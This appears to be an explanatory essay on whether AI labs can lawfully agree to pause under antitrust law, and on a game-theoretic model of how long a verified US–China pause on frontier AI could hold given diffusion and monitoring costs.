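American antitrust law may forbid companies to agree on a slowdown, because it prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal almost automatically, and weigh the benefits and harms of others. Someone who loses money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times the loss.

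Felstead examines the worry that AI laboratories that cooperate might restrict output, fix prices, divide markets or share commercially sensitive information. A joint pause most directly raises the worry about restricting output, because companies would be agreeing to produce fewer or weaker models than they otherwise would. OpenAI's Charter could also conflict with competition law, since under it OpenAI might agree with a competitor to stop competing.

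Two older American cases show why good intentions might not be enough to make an agreement between competitors legal. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large carmakers of conspiring to slow the development of equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled by agreeing not to do so. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional association's ban on engineers bidding against each other on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that a general claim that competition is unsafe can't justify such an agreement, and that only Congress could make an exception.

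The carmakers' case also shows a danger of allowing such agreements. Companies that are allowed to discuss how fast to develop a technology can slow down safety improvements as well as risky developments, if the safety improvements cost money and customers don't pay for them.

Other kinds of cooperation carry less legal risk. Felstead's list includes sharing news of accidents, exchanging safety methods, pooling computing power for safety work and testing one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Six companies also share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has published few details about how this works. Felstead notes that the possibility of a lawsuit may deter useful cooperation even where it is legal. The American authorities added to this uncertainty in 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration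 between competitors without replacing them.

Felstead proposes new legislation or official guidance. Congress could model the legislation on existing laws that reduce the legal risk for companies that do joint research or share computer security information in specified ways. Those laws suit joint testing better than a pause, because Congress wrote them to help companies do more together. After Anthropic's essay in June, Felstead returned to the harder case of a pause in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) and concluded that antitrust law might prevent one that was coordinated and verified.

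Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver under which the government would let companies discuss safety without having to take part itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse", but they offer a way to organise safety talks. The European Union couldn't easily grant such a waiver. Constantin explains that it stopped issuing individual exemptions in 2004, and the nearest thing it has to protection for standards agreed between competitors covers only environmental and other sustainability agreements.

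There are two ways around the problem. A government can impose a limit itself, so that the companies are obeying a law rather than making an agreement. Companies can also slow down independently, each responding to what it sees the others do, which American law generally allows if they haven't arranged it between them. OpenAI's decision to admit evaluators followed Anthropic's within about a day and required no contract. The pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model works the same way, but it requires each company to see quickly what the others are doing. Published reports from evaluators could therefore partly substitute for an agreement.

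### A pause between two countries

A limit on American companies doesn't apply to their foreign competitors. In his second essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't limit either country's research.

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper by Gan, models what a real limit would require. In its model, a leading country and a follower are heading for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower is six months behind and advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month.

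Suppose the leader stops. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, it catches up after

T = ln(1 + u)/δ

months, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If δ is 13.2% and u is 3.9, the follower needs 12 months. This is twice its original lag, because as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped, less remains to be copied. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

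In Gan's full model, research speeds up as AI and computing improve. Gan chose the follower's research and diffusion speeds so that it starts six months behind the leader and catches up in 12 months if the leader halts. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project. With these speeds, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress, though nobody has measured this share in reality.

A leader that wants to pause therefore has more time if its follower mainly copies than if the follower is just as fast but does its own research. The leader would have still more time if less of its knowledge leaked. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the time to catch up from 12 months to 14.9. Defences against distillation could help a country slow down in this way, though they block only one route by which knowledge spreads.

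#### Slowing down alone

If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe in the scenario is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces it to 29%, and one by both countries reduces it to 27%. Whether the follower joins matters mainly for longer pauses, because after a year the follower would overtake a leader that had paused alone.

The foreign rival also changes Gan's earlier results for American laboratories. Under the common rule that lowered their chance of catastrophe to 6%, they could use only 0.06% of computing power for capability research, and the rival would overtake them after about 14 months. They need to devote at least 0.85% to capability research to stay ahead until the end. Among fixed shares that keep the lead, 2.5% gives the best balance of risk and delay, but the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. Raising safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, with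 5% for capability research, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 41%.

Some limits increase risk. Gan tested a rule that requires laboratories to do their research with an older model, much like Amodei's waiting period. The rule lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%, but raises the total risk from 80% to 87% when the follower is racing. It slows the leader most near the end of the race, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the less careful follower time to catch up. Amodei's fourteen-day wait would presumably change both risks much less.

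#### How long an agreement can last

Each country would like the other to stop while it secretly continues. In Gan's example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other stays paused, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If the cheating is caught in time, the other country resumes racing and both get 1.0.

Let p be the chance of catching a cheater in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

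2.5 ≥ p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2,

which requires p to be at least 32%. At the start of the pause, inspectors have 12 months to catch a cheating follower before it draws level with the leader. Fairly light monitoring is enough, the kind that would take an average of 31 months to discover a secret project.

Inspection gets harder as the pause goes on because computing power doubles every six months even when research has stopped. A secret project that begins later has more chips and advances faster. The follower would need 8.6 months to catch up if it began cheating one year into the pause, but only 5.7 months if it began after two. Keeping the chance of detection at 32% then takes more inspections, and each country will pay no more for them than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's numbers, the cost becomes too high once the follower can catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9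 months into the pause.

The table shows how this date moves when one assumption changes.

| Change to the example | Last month at which both countries would keep to the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause never begins |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
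| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower starts at the same speed, but only 41% of its progress comes from diffusion | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | The pause never begins |

The AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and countries would train models only at audited sites. Based on Gan's numbers, the pause could last five years only if monitoring were much cheaper or the growth of computing power were limited.

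The dates are only illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without data. Two other assumptions matter at least as much. One is that the danger from both countries ends as soon as either reaches AI that surpasses human scientists, perhaps because that country can then protect everyone. On this assumption, a two-year joint pause cuts the chance of catastrophe to 7%. If each country's AI instead stays dangerous until that country also reaches this level, the chance with the pause is 79%, hardly lower than in a race.

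The agreement also rests on the assumption that a country will lose something important if its rival catches up during the pause. In Gan's scenario, the leader can restart on schedule after 36 months and still finish first. A secret advance by the follower therefore matters only if the follower can use a temporary lead, for instance to put pressure on the other country.

The payoffs also assume a milder danger than the rest of the paper does. If both countries believed that a race carried an 80% risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a secret advance by racing, and a follower that knew this would have no reason to fear detection. The leader's threat to resume racing becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If AI is much safer, with a 25% risk at full speed,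 the countries gain so little from cooperating that they would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.
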